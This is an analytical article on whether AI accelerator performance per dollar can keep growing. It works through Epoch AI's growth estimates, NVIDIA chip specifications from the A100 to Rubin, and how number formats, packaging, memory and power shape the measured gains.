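# Can AI accelerators keep doubling in performance per dollar when packaging, optics and power are scarce?

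## What an accelerator consists of and how its progress is measured

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Forecasters of AI progress must estimate how much computing a future budget will buy, and most assume that the amount of computing per dollar spent on accelerators will grow at a roughly steady rate each year.

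Small differences in that rate compound into large ones over several years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, growth of 49% a year would multiply performance per dollar by 7.3, while growth of 36% would multiply it by 4.7 and growth of 66% by 12.6. Two forecasters who accept the same data can therefore differ by a factor of 2.7 in the performance per dollar they project for 2030, even before they make any assumptions about budgets.

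Forecasters often state the rate as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at constant growth. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year reaches (1 + g)^t times its starting value after t years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Growth of 49% a year gives a doubling time of T = 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. Growth of 36% a year gives T = 0.693 / 0.307, or about 2.3 years. A doubling time converts to an annual growth rate through g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year.

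The formula describes steady growth but is no reason to expect it. Whether the growth lasts depends on physical parts that are scarce in 2026. Following a single accelerator from the factory to the data centre helps show where each shortage limits growth.

### From wafer to working data centre

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is a convenient example because the company has described the machine at every level. The specifications below come from NVIDIA, which also says the rack that houses the chip is in full production.

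The chip begins as part of a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon on which a manufacturer prints circuits. TSMC, of Taiwan, manufactures most leading accelerator chips. The factory cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies, and Epoch AI estimates that each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure, according to Tom's Hardware. This maximum is called the reticle limit. A designer who wants more silicon than that must join two or more dies. NVIDIA says Rubin, for example, has two compute dies with a total of 336 billion transistors.

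The compute dies do the arithmetic but hold little data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips, sits beside them and supplies the data. Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, with a bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes per second. At its peak of 50 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), the GPU can do about 2,300 operations for every byte that arrives from memory. A task that needs fewer operations per byte leaves part of the arithmetic hardware idle. On Blackwell, the previous generation, the ratio was about 1,250. It has risen because peak arithmetic has grown fivefold and memory bandwidth only 2.8-fold, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall.

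To work at such speeds, the dies and memory need thousands of short, fine connections, packed far more densely than a circuit board allows. An interposer, a thin wiring layer underneath them, supplies these connections. Advanced packaging mounts the dies and HBM on this layer, and TSMC's main process for it is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Packaging lets several dies and their memory work as one chip larger than any machine could print. TSMC's *CoWoS* page gives 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, as the limit for an interposer made of one piece of silicon. For larger packages, TSMC recommends interposers with polymer and copper wiring, or with small silicon bridges embedded in a moulded layer.

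In its model of chip production, Epoch AI assumes that a factory finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The HBM has to be available by then because packaging attaches it to the dies. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging capacity is therefore enough to hold back the finished chip, even if the other two are plentiful.

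A packaged GPU needs other hardware to do useful work. In NVIDIA's design, two Rubin GPUs and one general-purpose processor form a module, and two modules share a server tray with network cards, power delivery and liquid cooling. Eighteen trays make up the NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs. Inside the rack, NVLink switches connect every GPU to every other at 3.6 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat the rack as one large accelerator. A group linked this tightly is called a scale-up domain. A slower scale-out network joins these groups into a cluster and gives each Rubin GPU 1.6 terabits per second. A byte has eight bits and the NVLink figure counts traffic in both directions, so a GPU can send data to another GPU in its rack about nine times as fast as to one in a different rack.

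At these speeds, an electrical signal in a copper cable fades within a few metres, so longer links send light through glass fibre. These optical links let accelerators that are too far apart for copper exchange data quickly enough to share one job. The devices that turn electrical signals into light usually plug into the front panel of a switch. Co-packaged optics (CPO) move them into the package of the switch or processor. NVIDIA claims that its new Ethernet switches built this way improve the network's power efficiency about fivefold.

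Everything else in the building costs money too. NVIDIA's next unit up is a pod of 40 racks. Its 1,152 Rubin GPUs fill 16 of them, and the other 24 hold equipment such as storage, general-purpose processors and specialised chips for fast responses.

Electrical power limits how many accelerators a site can run at once, because both computation and cooling use energy. NVIDIA estimates that roughly 30% of the electricity is lost to conversion, distribution and cooling before it reaches the GPUs, counting from the power station and so including losses on the grid. All-in power is more useful to a site's owner. It is the electricity drawn from the utility per accelerator, including its share of networking, cooling and losses within the site. Supplying that power is slow. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while the last stages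 of making a chip take weeks, so finished chips can sit unused until a data centre is ready.

### Four measures of progress

"Accelerators are getting better" can refer to at least four different ratios, and they do not move together.

**Peak performance per chip** is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it were never held up. The figure is meaningful only with a number format, which sets how many bits represent each value. Common formats use 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Epoch AI explains that formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computing, and that developers have moved towards fewer bits as hardware for them has appeared. Halving the number of bits can therefore double a chip's peak performance.

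Total processing performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying the peak number of operations per second by the bit width of the format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists NVIDIA's H100, a GPU of the generation before Blackwell, at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore about 15,840 in either format (990 × 16 or 1,980 × 8, with operations counted in trillions). A United States export rule in the Federal Register (2026) applies case-by-case review to certain chips bound for China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

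TPP still leaves some ambiguity. For Rubin, NVIDIA quotes 50 petaflops in its 4-bit format for inference (running a finished model) but 35 for training, so the chip's TPP is either 200,000 or 140,000. The higher number relies on a hardware compression feature. TPP can also vary between formats. The H100's ordinary 32-bit units perform 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,144, less than a seventh of the figure for its specialised low-precision units.

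**Price-performance** is peak performance divided by the purchase price of the chip. The 49% figure refers to this measure. Each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total TPP of all chips sold by what buyers paid, so the best-selling chips count most. The price covers the accelerator card or module, including the seller's profit, but not the rest of the server. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Epoch prices NVIDIA's chips at what outside customers pay and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Price-performance can therefore change with profit margins even when the engineering stays the same. It also depends on the number format used to measure performance. The long-run chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance, so it misses most of what low-precision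 units have added.

**Performance per watt** is performance divided by electrical power. It matters most when a site has a fixed power supply, because the owner can add computing only by getting more from each watt. Suppliers increasingly state it for whole systems, in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per second per megawatt. NVIDIA reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out its hardware, measured a tenfold gain on this measure from the Blackwell rack to the Rubin rack. The chip's peak performance rose only fivefold, before allowing for any change in the power it draws, so a factor of at least two must have come from elsewhere, such as memory, links or software. The test used only one model, DeepSeek-R1, and another might show a different ratio.

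**Compute per deployed dollar** is the measure needed to forecast AI progress. It is the useful computing obtained from installed, powered hardware, divided by the total cost of ownership (TCO). TCO covers chips, servers, networking, the building, electricity and capital, and is usually expressed per accelerator-hour. Unlike price-performance, this measure counts useful rather than peak computing and includes costs beyond the chip. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak, depending on the model and on how engineers divide the work.

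Price-performance can improve much more than compute per deployed dollar. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, and housing and running it over its life costs another $30,000. Its successor costs the same and is twice as fast, but it draws twice the power, which doubles the cost of housing and running it to $60,000. Price-performance has doubled, but compute per deployed dollar has risen by only a third, from one unit per $60,000 to two per $90,000.

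Useful output can also grow faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Forecasts that use peak performance as a proxy for useful work can therefore be too high or too low.

### Slower, fewer or dearer devices

When people say a component shortage will slow down compute, they could mean any of three effects, which have very different consequences for what a dollar buys.

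A bottleneck can make each device slower than its designers intended, for instance because the package cannot grow any larger. Compute per dollar need not fall as much as speed. If a device has half the planned speed and also costs half as much to make and run, a buyer can get the planned computing for the same money by using two. Compute per dollar falls when some costs, such as cables and network ports, do not shrink with the device, and when a larger number of devices spends more time exchanging data. NVIDIA notes that when links within the scale-up domain are too slow, GPUs sit idle and the cost of each token rises. If the two half-speed devices together do 90% of the useful work of the one they replace, for the same total cost, compute per dollar falls by 10%, compared with a 50% drop in speed per device.

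A bottleneck can also limit how many devices factories can make or sites can switch on. Total computing power then grows more slowly, but compute per dollar does not change, because each device still does the same work for the same price. In Epoch AI's current figures, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Dividing the first by the second suggests that spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, though this estimate is rough because the two trends cover slightly different periods. If a shortage of packages had held spending flat without changing prices, total computing power would have grown only about 1.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar would have grown at the same rate as before.

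Third, each unit of computing may cost more, which directly lowers compute per dollar. Memory suppliers may raise their prices, or a site may have to pay extra for electricity. Packaging failures also raise the cost, since they can ruin the dies and memory already attached. If one package in ten failed, each good package would require 1.11 sets of components on average. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC claims a 98% success rate for its current large packages, which would lower the figure to 1.02, so this cost is small for now.

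A shortage of devices often makes them more expensive, because buyers bid against one another and sellers widen their margins. Idle hardware also raises the cost of computing, though less visibly. If a chip stays competitive for four years but spends the first six months in storage because the data centre has no power, its owner has paid the full price for seven-eighths of the computing. A forecast should count that loss as a higher cost per unit of computing, even though the purchase price did not change.

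## Choosing a historical growth rate

Published estimates of how fast AI hardware improves range from about 20% to 90% a year. Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things, such as speed per chip or operations per dollar. The rest comes from choices about which chips to count, what period to cover and whose prices to use.

### Estimates made before 2026

The two best-known rates are rules of thumb, and neither involves price. Moore's law holds that the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years.

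In 2022 Epoch AI compared both with data on real products. It merged two existing datasets to get 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each GPU's 32-bit performance by its price. It took Moore's law to mean that operations per second double every two years. In 2023 it studied 47 accelerators that researchers commonly used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023, again mainly at 32-bit precision. The table shows the results, with 95% intervals for the 2022 study and 90% for the 2023 study.

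| Source | Measure | Sample | Doubling time in years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Operations per second | – | 2.0 | 41% |
| Huang's law | Operations per second | – | 1.1 | 90% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Operations per dollar, all GPUs | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| | Operations per dollar, GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| | Operations per dollar, best value each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
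| Epoch AI, 2023 | Operations per second | 45 | 2.3 (2.1–2.6) | 35% |
| | Operations per dollar | 33 | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | 39% |
| | Operations per watt | 43 | 3.0 (2.7–3.3) | 26% |
| | Memory capacity | 47 | 4 (3–6) | 19% |
| | Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 (3–5) | 19% |

The 2022 study gives three rates of price-performance growth from one dataset, including 40% a year for GPUs used in machine learning and 26% for the best-value GPU available each month. Epoch AI suspected that the higher rate partly reflected AI laboratories' gradual switch to better GPUs. It settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called anything below two years or above three implausible. Its current estimate of 1.7 years falls outside that range.

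Both studies understate progress in AI chips because they rely on 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI later tracked the 16-bit performance of chips released up to 2025 and found that it grew 36% a year. This figure measures growth in chip speed, though forecasters sometimes treat it as growth in price-performance. The two differ because chip prices have changed a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the release price of NVIDIA's flagship rose from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022.

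Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, used prices closer to what a data centre owner pays. Epoch AI divided the price of a complete eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the cost of the server and its internal links. It then adjusted for inflation with a producer price index.

Data on whole clusters give a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's summary of the same research, which covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, reports that their computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives about 32% more performance per hardware dollar each year. This estimate is rough because it divides one fitted trend by another, but it uses data from installed systems and includes hardware beyond the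 chip.

### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The 49% figure comes from the 2026 study in which Epoch AI averaged performance per dollar over all the chips sold. In symbols, the average for each quarter is:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here i stands for each type of chip, TPPᵢ is its total processing performance and unitsᵢ is the number sold that quarter. The study covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, with prices in constant 2025 dollars.

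This average can rise quickly even when no individual chip improves. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on the H100 and the closely related H200, and $7.7 billion on the GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the data. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1 per dollar, the older chips scored 0.90 and the GB200 scored 1.72, for an average of 1.13. In the next quarter, spending on the older chips fell to $8.7 billion and spending on the GB200 rose to $19.8 billion, which lifted the average to 1.50. Nearly all of the increase came from buyers switching to the newer chip. The GB200's own score rose only from 1.72 to 1.73, and a cut in the H100's price explains only a small part of the increase.

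The full series follows the same pattern, with performance per dollar growing by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. On average, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. Epoch AI calculated a single growth rate of 49% a year from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values. If growth had been constant, all 12 logarithms would lie on that line.

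### How much the rate depends on timing

Epoch AI also gives the values at either end of the series. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. That is a 2.5-fold increase over 11 quarters, or 2.75 years, so the annual growth rate is:

2.5^(1/2.75) − 1 ≈ 40%

The fitted line is steeper because it is based on every quarter, and values stayed low for a year and a half before climbing.

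The 40% figure also depends on the starting quarter. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent less than $4 billion, and almost a third of it went to a mixed group of chips with unusually good value, which raised the starting point. Measuring from the second quarter gives 48% a year. The choice of period affects fitted rates even more. The same method gives 19% a year for 2023 and 2024 alone, and 83% for 2024 and 2025. A forecaster who used only the most recent two years would have concluded that progress was slow at the end of 2024 and extremely fast a year later.

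Both rates correctly describe their periods. They differ because the 12 quarters contain only about one full transition between generations, from the H100 to Blackwell, and transitions vary in size. The table behind the study also includes NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020. The H100 offered 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023, while the GB200 offered 91% more than the H100 in late 2024.

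A period with two transitions gives a lower rate. The GB300, an improved Blackwell chip, entered the sales data in mid-2025. It offered about 3.7 times the performance per dollar that the A100 did in early 2023. That is growth of about 30% a year when spread over the five years since the A100's release. Adjusting for inflation between 2020 and 2023 would add a few percentage points.

Epoch's interval of 36% to 66% does not fully capture this problem. It comes from bootstrap resampling, which repeats the fit on many random redraws of the data. This can show how much the result depends on individual data points, but it cannot predict the size or timing of the next transition. The sales figures add further uncertainty, since most 90% intervals for the number of chips sold in their source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, span a factor of about two.

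There are already signs of a pause. Performance per dollar rose by only 2% to 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If average performance per dollar stayed level through the first half of 2026, growth since early 2023, measured between the first and last data points, would fall from 40% to 33% a year. The fitted rate would fall only to 47%, so Epoch's headline figure could stay high well into a pause.

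### Which chips, whose price and which dollars

A forecaster could track the best available chip instead of the average purchase. In the 2026 study, that chip is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. It was already on sale in the third quarter of 2024 and still had the highest performance per dollar at the end of 2025. The best available performance per dollar therefore did not improve for more than a year, while the average across purchases more than doubled. The average better reflects what the industry's spending buys, but some of its growth came from buyers switching to existing chips that offered better value, which can continue only while such chips remain to switch to.

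The TPU leads partly because Epoch prices in-house chips, including Amazon's Trainium, at procurement cost. A shift towards in-house chips therefore raises average performance per dollar. If buyers had moved a tenth of their late-2025 spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e, the average would have risen by about 15% with no new chip on the market.

Such a shift may be under way. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. But Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its price figures to reflect what all customers pay. That adjustment could make TPUs look like worse value even if Google's costs stayed the same.

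Export controls also affect the average. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and it offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025, and without it the average that quarter would have been 9% higher. Sales collapsed after the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Its disappearance from the data raised the measured growth rate without giving any customer a better chip for the same money.

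How the series treats price changes matters more in a shortage. Epoch AI lowers the price of the H100 and H200 over time, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but holds each other chip's price constant. If scarce memory or packaging made the GB300 more expensive halfway through its production run, the series would not show the increase unless Epoch revised the price.

Inflation makes a smaller difference. The fitted growth rate is 45% in nominal dollars and 49% in constant dollars. The 45% rate applies to a budget stated in future nominal dollars, and the 49% rate to one in constant dollars. Pairing either rate with the other kind of budget counts inflation twice or not at all.

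Finally, the study counts chips sold, whereas AI developers use all the chips they have running, many of which are older. Performance per dollar averaged about 31% lower across all the purchases in the study from 2023 to 2025 than in the final quarter. A forecast of next year's purchases should start from the newest chips, but a forecast of all the computing available next year has to include the older ones.

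### A longer comparison

To show progress over a longer period, Epoch AI compares the GB300 with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance and, in 2025 dollars, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is an average gain of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the fitted rate for 2023 to 2025.

The match with 49% depends on how performance is defined. In Epoch AI's chip data, 16-bit performance rose from about 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 2,500 trillion on Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. That is a 130-fold increase, so the rest of the 200-fold gain must come from formats with fewer bits. Counting only 16-bit operations, the GB300 delivers about 24 times the P100's performance per dollar, which implies growth of 42% a year. Even this rate includes a one-time gain from specialised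 matrix units, which the P100 lacked.

The choice of format also affects the recent figures. The GB200 and GB300 have the same peak 16-bit performance, yet the GB300 scores 32% higher on performance per dollar in the 2026 study. If the GB300 had matched the GB200's score, growth from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 would have been 33% a year instead of 40%.

### A range for forecasting

A reasonable range for historical price-performance growth is 30% to 49% a year in constant dollars, or a doubling every 2.6 to 1.7 years.

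Several methods support the lower end. Rahman's estimate for complete servers is 30% a year, the supercomputer data imply about 32%, and the two transitions from the A100 to the GB300 give a little over 30%. Epoch AI still says performance per dollar across chip generations has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. A much lower estimate would have to rely on 32-bit performance, which misses improvements that AI developers use, or on the best-value GPUs of 2006 to 2021, many of which no AI laboratory would have bought.

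The upper end is Epoch's fitted rate for 2023 to 2025. It is the best available measure of what buyers got for their money in those years, but a forecaster who uses it assumes that gains as large as Blackwell's will keep coming at a similar pace. The 66% at the top of Epoch's interval would require even larger or more frequent gains, and no price-performance series longer than a few years has sustained that rate.

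A sensible single figure is 40% a year. It is close to the rates for machine-learning GPUs in the 2022 and 2023 studies, the growth between the first and last quarters of the 2026 study, and the rate from comparing the P100 with the GB300 at 16-bit precision. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, 40% annual growth would multiply performance per dollar by 5.4, compared with 3.7 at 30% and 7.3 at 49%.

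## Separating repeatable gains from one-time gains

Whether growth of 40% a year can continue depends on where past gains came from. Chip designers can raise peak performance by fitting more transistors into each square millimetre, putting more silicon in a package, using narrower number formats, reassigning circuits from one format to another, or supplying more power. Transistor density has risen for decades with new manufacturing processes, but a designer can move from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic only once.

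### Five NVIDIA chips compared

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the A100 to Rubin show how much each method has contributed. The figures below are per GPU, although GB200 and GB300 are strictly the names of modules that combine GPUs with a general-purpose processor. Most specifications for the H100 and the two Blackwell chips come from NVIDIA, and release dates and 16-bit throughput come from Epoch AI. Rubin's throughput and memory come from NVIDIA, and its manufacturing process and power come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

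| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2020 | Sept 2022 | June 2024 | Aug 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Area per die, mm² | 826 | 814 | Up to 858 | Up to 858 | Up to 858 |
| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| BF16, petaflops, dense | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
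| 8-bit, petaflops, dense / sparse | 0.62 / 1.25 (integers only) | 2 / 4 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 | 17.5 / – |
| FP4, petaflops, dense / sparse | – | – | 10 / 20 | 15 / 20 | 35 / 50 |
| Memory, GB | 40 | 80 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1.6 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Maximum power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |

NVIDIA does not give an exact area for the Blackwell dies but describes them as reticle-limited, which puts each at no more than 858 square millimetres. Rubin's memory bandwidth is lower than the 22 terabytes per second NVIDIA announced in January. Chu and colleagues predicted a shortfall because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speeds NVIDIA wanted.

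Dense throughput counts every multiplication, while sparse throughput assumes the chip can skip some that involve a zero. NVIDIA's chips from the A100 to Blackwell could double their speed if programmers forced two of every four values to zero. According to Chu and colleagues, programmers mostly ignored this option because it made models less accurate. Dense figures are therefore the better basis for comparison.

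Using dense or sparse figures can change the size of an advertised gain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) reported that, at Rubin's launch, NVIDIA advertised a fivefold gain over Blackwell in inference. This compares Rubin's 50 petaflops, which NVIDIA's specifications label as sparse, with Blackwell's 10 dense petaflops. The gain is 3.5-fold if both figures are dense and 2.5-fold if both are sparse.

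Rubin can apply sparsity automatically while a model runs, which might make the feature more useful than the older version. In February, Chu and colleagues described the method as skipping zeros already in the data, which would not reduce accuracy. In July, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, described a mode that keeps two of every four intermediate values and sets the other two to zero. Ibarra and colleagues note that NVIDIA has published no accuracy data for this mode. A forecast should use 35 petaflops until someone publishes that data.

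### Splitting each step into factors

Peak dense throughput can be written as a product of five factors:

peak throughput = dies × transistors per die × BF16 throughput per transistor × (16 / b) × r

Here b is the number of bits in the narrowest floating-point format the chip supports, and r measures how far the designers have favoured that format over BF16. If a chip does exactly twice as many operations each time the number of bits halves, r equals 1. It is above 1 when the chip does more than that because the designers have given the narrow format extra circuits.

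GB300, for example, performs 15 petaflops in FP4 and 2.5 in BF16, a ratio of 6. The move from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4, so r is 6 / 4 = 1.5. Dividing each chip's factors by its predecessor's gives the results below, with small rounding differences.

| Step | Dies | Transistors per die | BF16 per transistor | Narrower format | Circuits reassigned | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
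| A100 to H100 | 1 | 1.48 | 2.15 | 2 | 1 | 6.35 |
| H100 to GB200 | 2 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 2 | 1 | 5.05 |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| GB300 to Rubin | 1 | 1.62 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.46 | 2.33 |
| A100 to Rubin | 2 | 3.10 | 2.07 | 4 | 2.19 | 112 |

Peak throughput per chip rose about 112-fold in just over six years. Narrower number formats and reassigned circuits together account for a factor of 8.75 (4 × 2.19), so without them the gain would have been about 13-fold.

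The H100 is the only chip in the table that does much more BF16 work per transistor than its predecessor. NVIDIA doubled the width of the matrix units in each processing block and raised the clock speed by about 30%. Since then, BF16 throughput has grown almost exactly in line with the number of transistors.

Blackwell's largest single gain in 16-bit performance came from adding a second die. This makes each chip faster but does much less for performance per dollar, since the second die costs about as much to make as the first. Limited package area also restricts how often designers can repeat this step.

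Transistors per die have increased mostly through higher density, because the dies were already close to the reticle limit. Density rose from 66 million transistors per square millimetre on the A100 to 98 million on the H100 and at least 121 million on Blackwell. Rubin's density is harder to calculate. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA moved the circuits for external links onto separate small dies, and NVIDIA counts 12 chips in each package, eight of which are memory stacks. Some of the 336 billion transistors may therefore sit outside the two compute dies, in which case the factor of 1.62 overstates the density gain.

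Higher power has no column of its own because it works through the other factors, mainly by allowing higher clock speeds and by letting more transistors switch at once. Its effect is easier to see in BF16 throughput per watt of maximum power:

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 teraflops per watt | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 1.79 | 1.74 |

On this measure, 16-bit efficiency has not improved since GB200. The Rubin figure assumes that the chip draws 2,300 watts at its rated throughput, but that is its maximum power, a design limit it may not reach in 16-bit work. Even so, the contrast with the two earlier steps is large. In FP4, Rubin performs about 1.8 times as many dense operations per watt as GB200.

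Raising the power of a given chip also brings diminishing returns. A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy a transistor uses each time it switches rises with the square of the voltage. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200, which draws up to 1,200 watts, has roughly an eighth more 16-bit throughput than the B200, a version of the same silicon that draws up to 1,000 watts. NVIDIA offers Rubin buyers two default settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. According to Chu and colleagues, the higher setting raises the whole rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less.

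Competition may explain why NVIDIA accepted that trade-off. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* cited an unofficial source who said NVIDIA had raised the chip's power limit from 1,800 watts to stay well ahead of AMD's next chip. If so, part of Rubin's advantage comes from NVIDIA's decision to use more electricity per chip.

### What changed between Blackwell and Rubin

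Rubin is the clearest case of uneven progress across formats. NVIDIA lists the combined throughput of a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which gives the following figures per GPU:

- BF16: 160 exaflops / 40,000 = 4 petaflops
- FP8: 700 exaflops / 40,000 = 17.5 petaflops
- FP4 for training: 1,400 exaflops / 40,000 = 35 petaflops

GB200 delivers 2.5 petaflops in BF16, 5 in FP8 and 10 in FP4, gains of 1.6-fold in BF16 and 3.5-fold in the other two formats. The number of transistors grew 1.62-fold. A developer who keeps using BF16 therefore gets a speedup that almost exactly matches the growth in transistors, while one who uses FP8 or FP4 gets more than twice as much.

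Chu and colleagues explain the 3.5-fold gain through the design of the chip. Rubin has 224 processing blocks, up from 160 on GB200, and each can do 32,768 FP4 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, up from 16,384. The clock runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second, up from 1.90 billion. Together these changes give:

(224 / 160) × (32,768 / 16,384) × (2.38 / 1.90) = 1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

The total can be checked as well. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, and 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion comes to 35 petaflops.

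NVIDIA doubled the width of the matrix units only for FP8 and FP4. For BF16, the remaining factors would give a gain of 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75, slightly more than the 1.6 in NVIDIA's specifications. A lower clock speed in 16-bit work would explain the difference, though NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

Ibarra and colleagues describe how the doubling works. A matrix multiplication combines rows of one matrix with columns of another, and the chip processes these rows and columns in short strips. Rubin handles strips twice as long in each step, so the same multiplication takes half as many clock cycles. The designers had to find room for the extra multipliers this requires.

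NVIDIA gained some of its FP4 throughput by reducing support for other number formats. Rubin's throughput for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations, is 33 teraflops, down from 40 on Blackwell, according to NVIDIA. Throughput for 8-bit integers has fallen much further. Rubin performs 0.25 quadrillion of these operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's figure, according to a specification table published by Wccftech. The trend began with GB300, which gained FP4 throughput partly by giving up 8-bit integer throughput, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reported.

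The losses matter less where software can emulate the missing circuits. NVIDIA now performs 64-bit matrix multiplication by passing the numbers through its low-precision units several times, and it claims this method reaches 200 teraflops on Rubin, compared with 67 on the H100's dedicated hardware. But designers can reassign only so much circuitry, because once they have cut a format to a small fraction of its former throughput, there is little left to take from it.

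### Why TPP does not remove the effect

Total processing performance multiplies operations per second by bit width, so it seems to put all formats on an equal footing. It does so only when r equals 1:

| TPP | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | – |
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | – |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

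Up to GB200, the choice of number format makes no difference to a chip's TPP. But Rubin's TPP is 60% higher than GB200's in BF16 and 250% higher in FP8 or FP4, so a series that uses each chip's highest TPP will show the 250% increase.

Designers can raise TPP by moving silicon to narrow formats, partly because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant binary digits it handles. BF16 has eight such digits, the most common type of FP8 has four, and FP4 has two, so the core of a multiplier has to combine 64 pairs of digits in BF16, 16 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. TPP gives an FP8 operation half the weight of a BF16 operation, but its multiplier needs only about a quarter of the area. Other parts of the chip, such as wiring and the circuits that add up results, shrink less, so the real saving is smaller, though still large enough to raise TPP.

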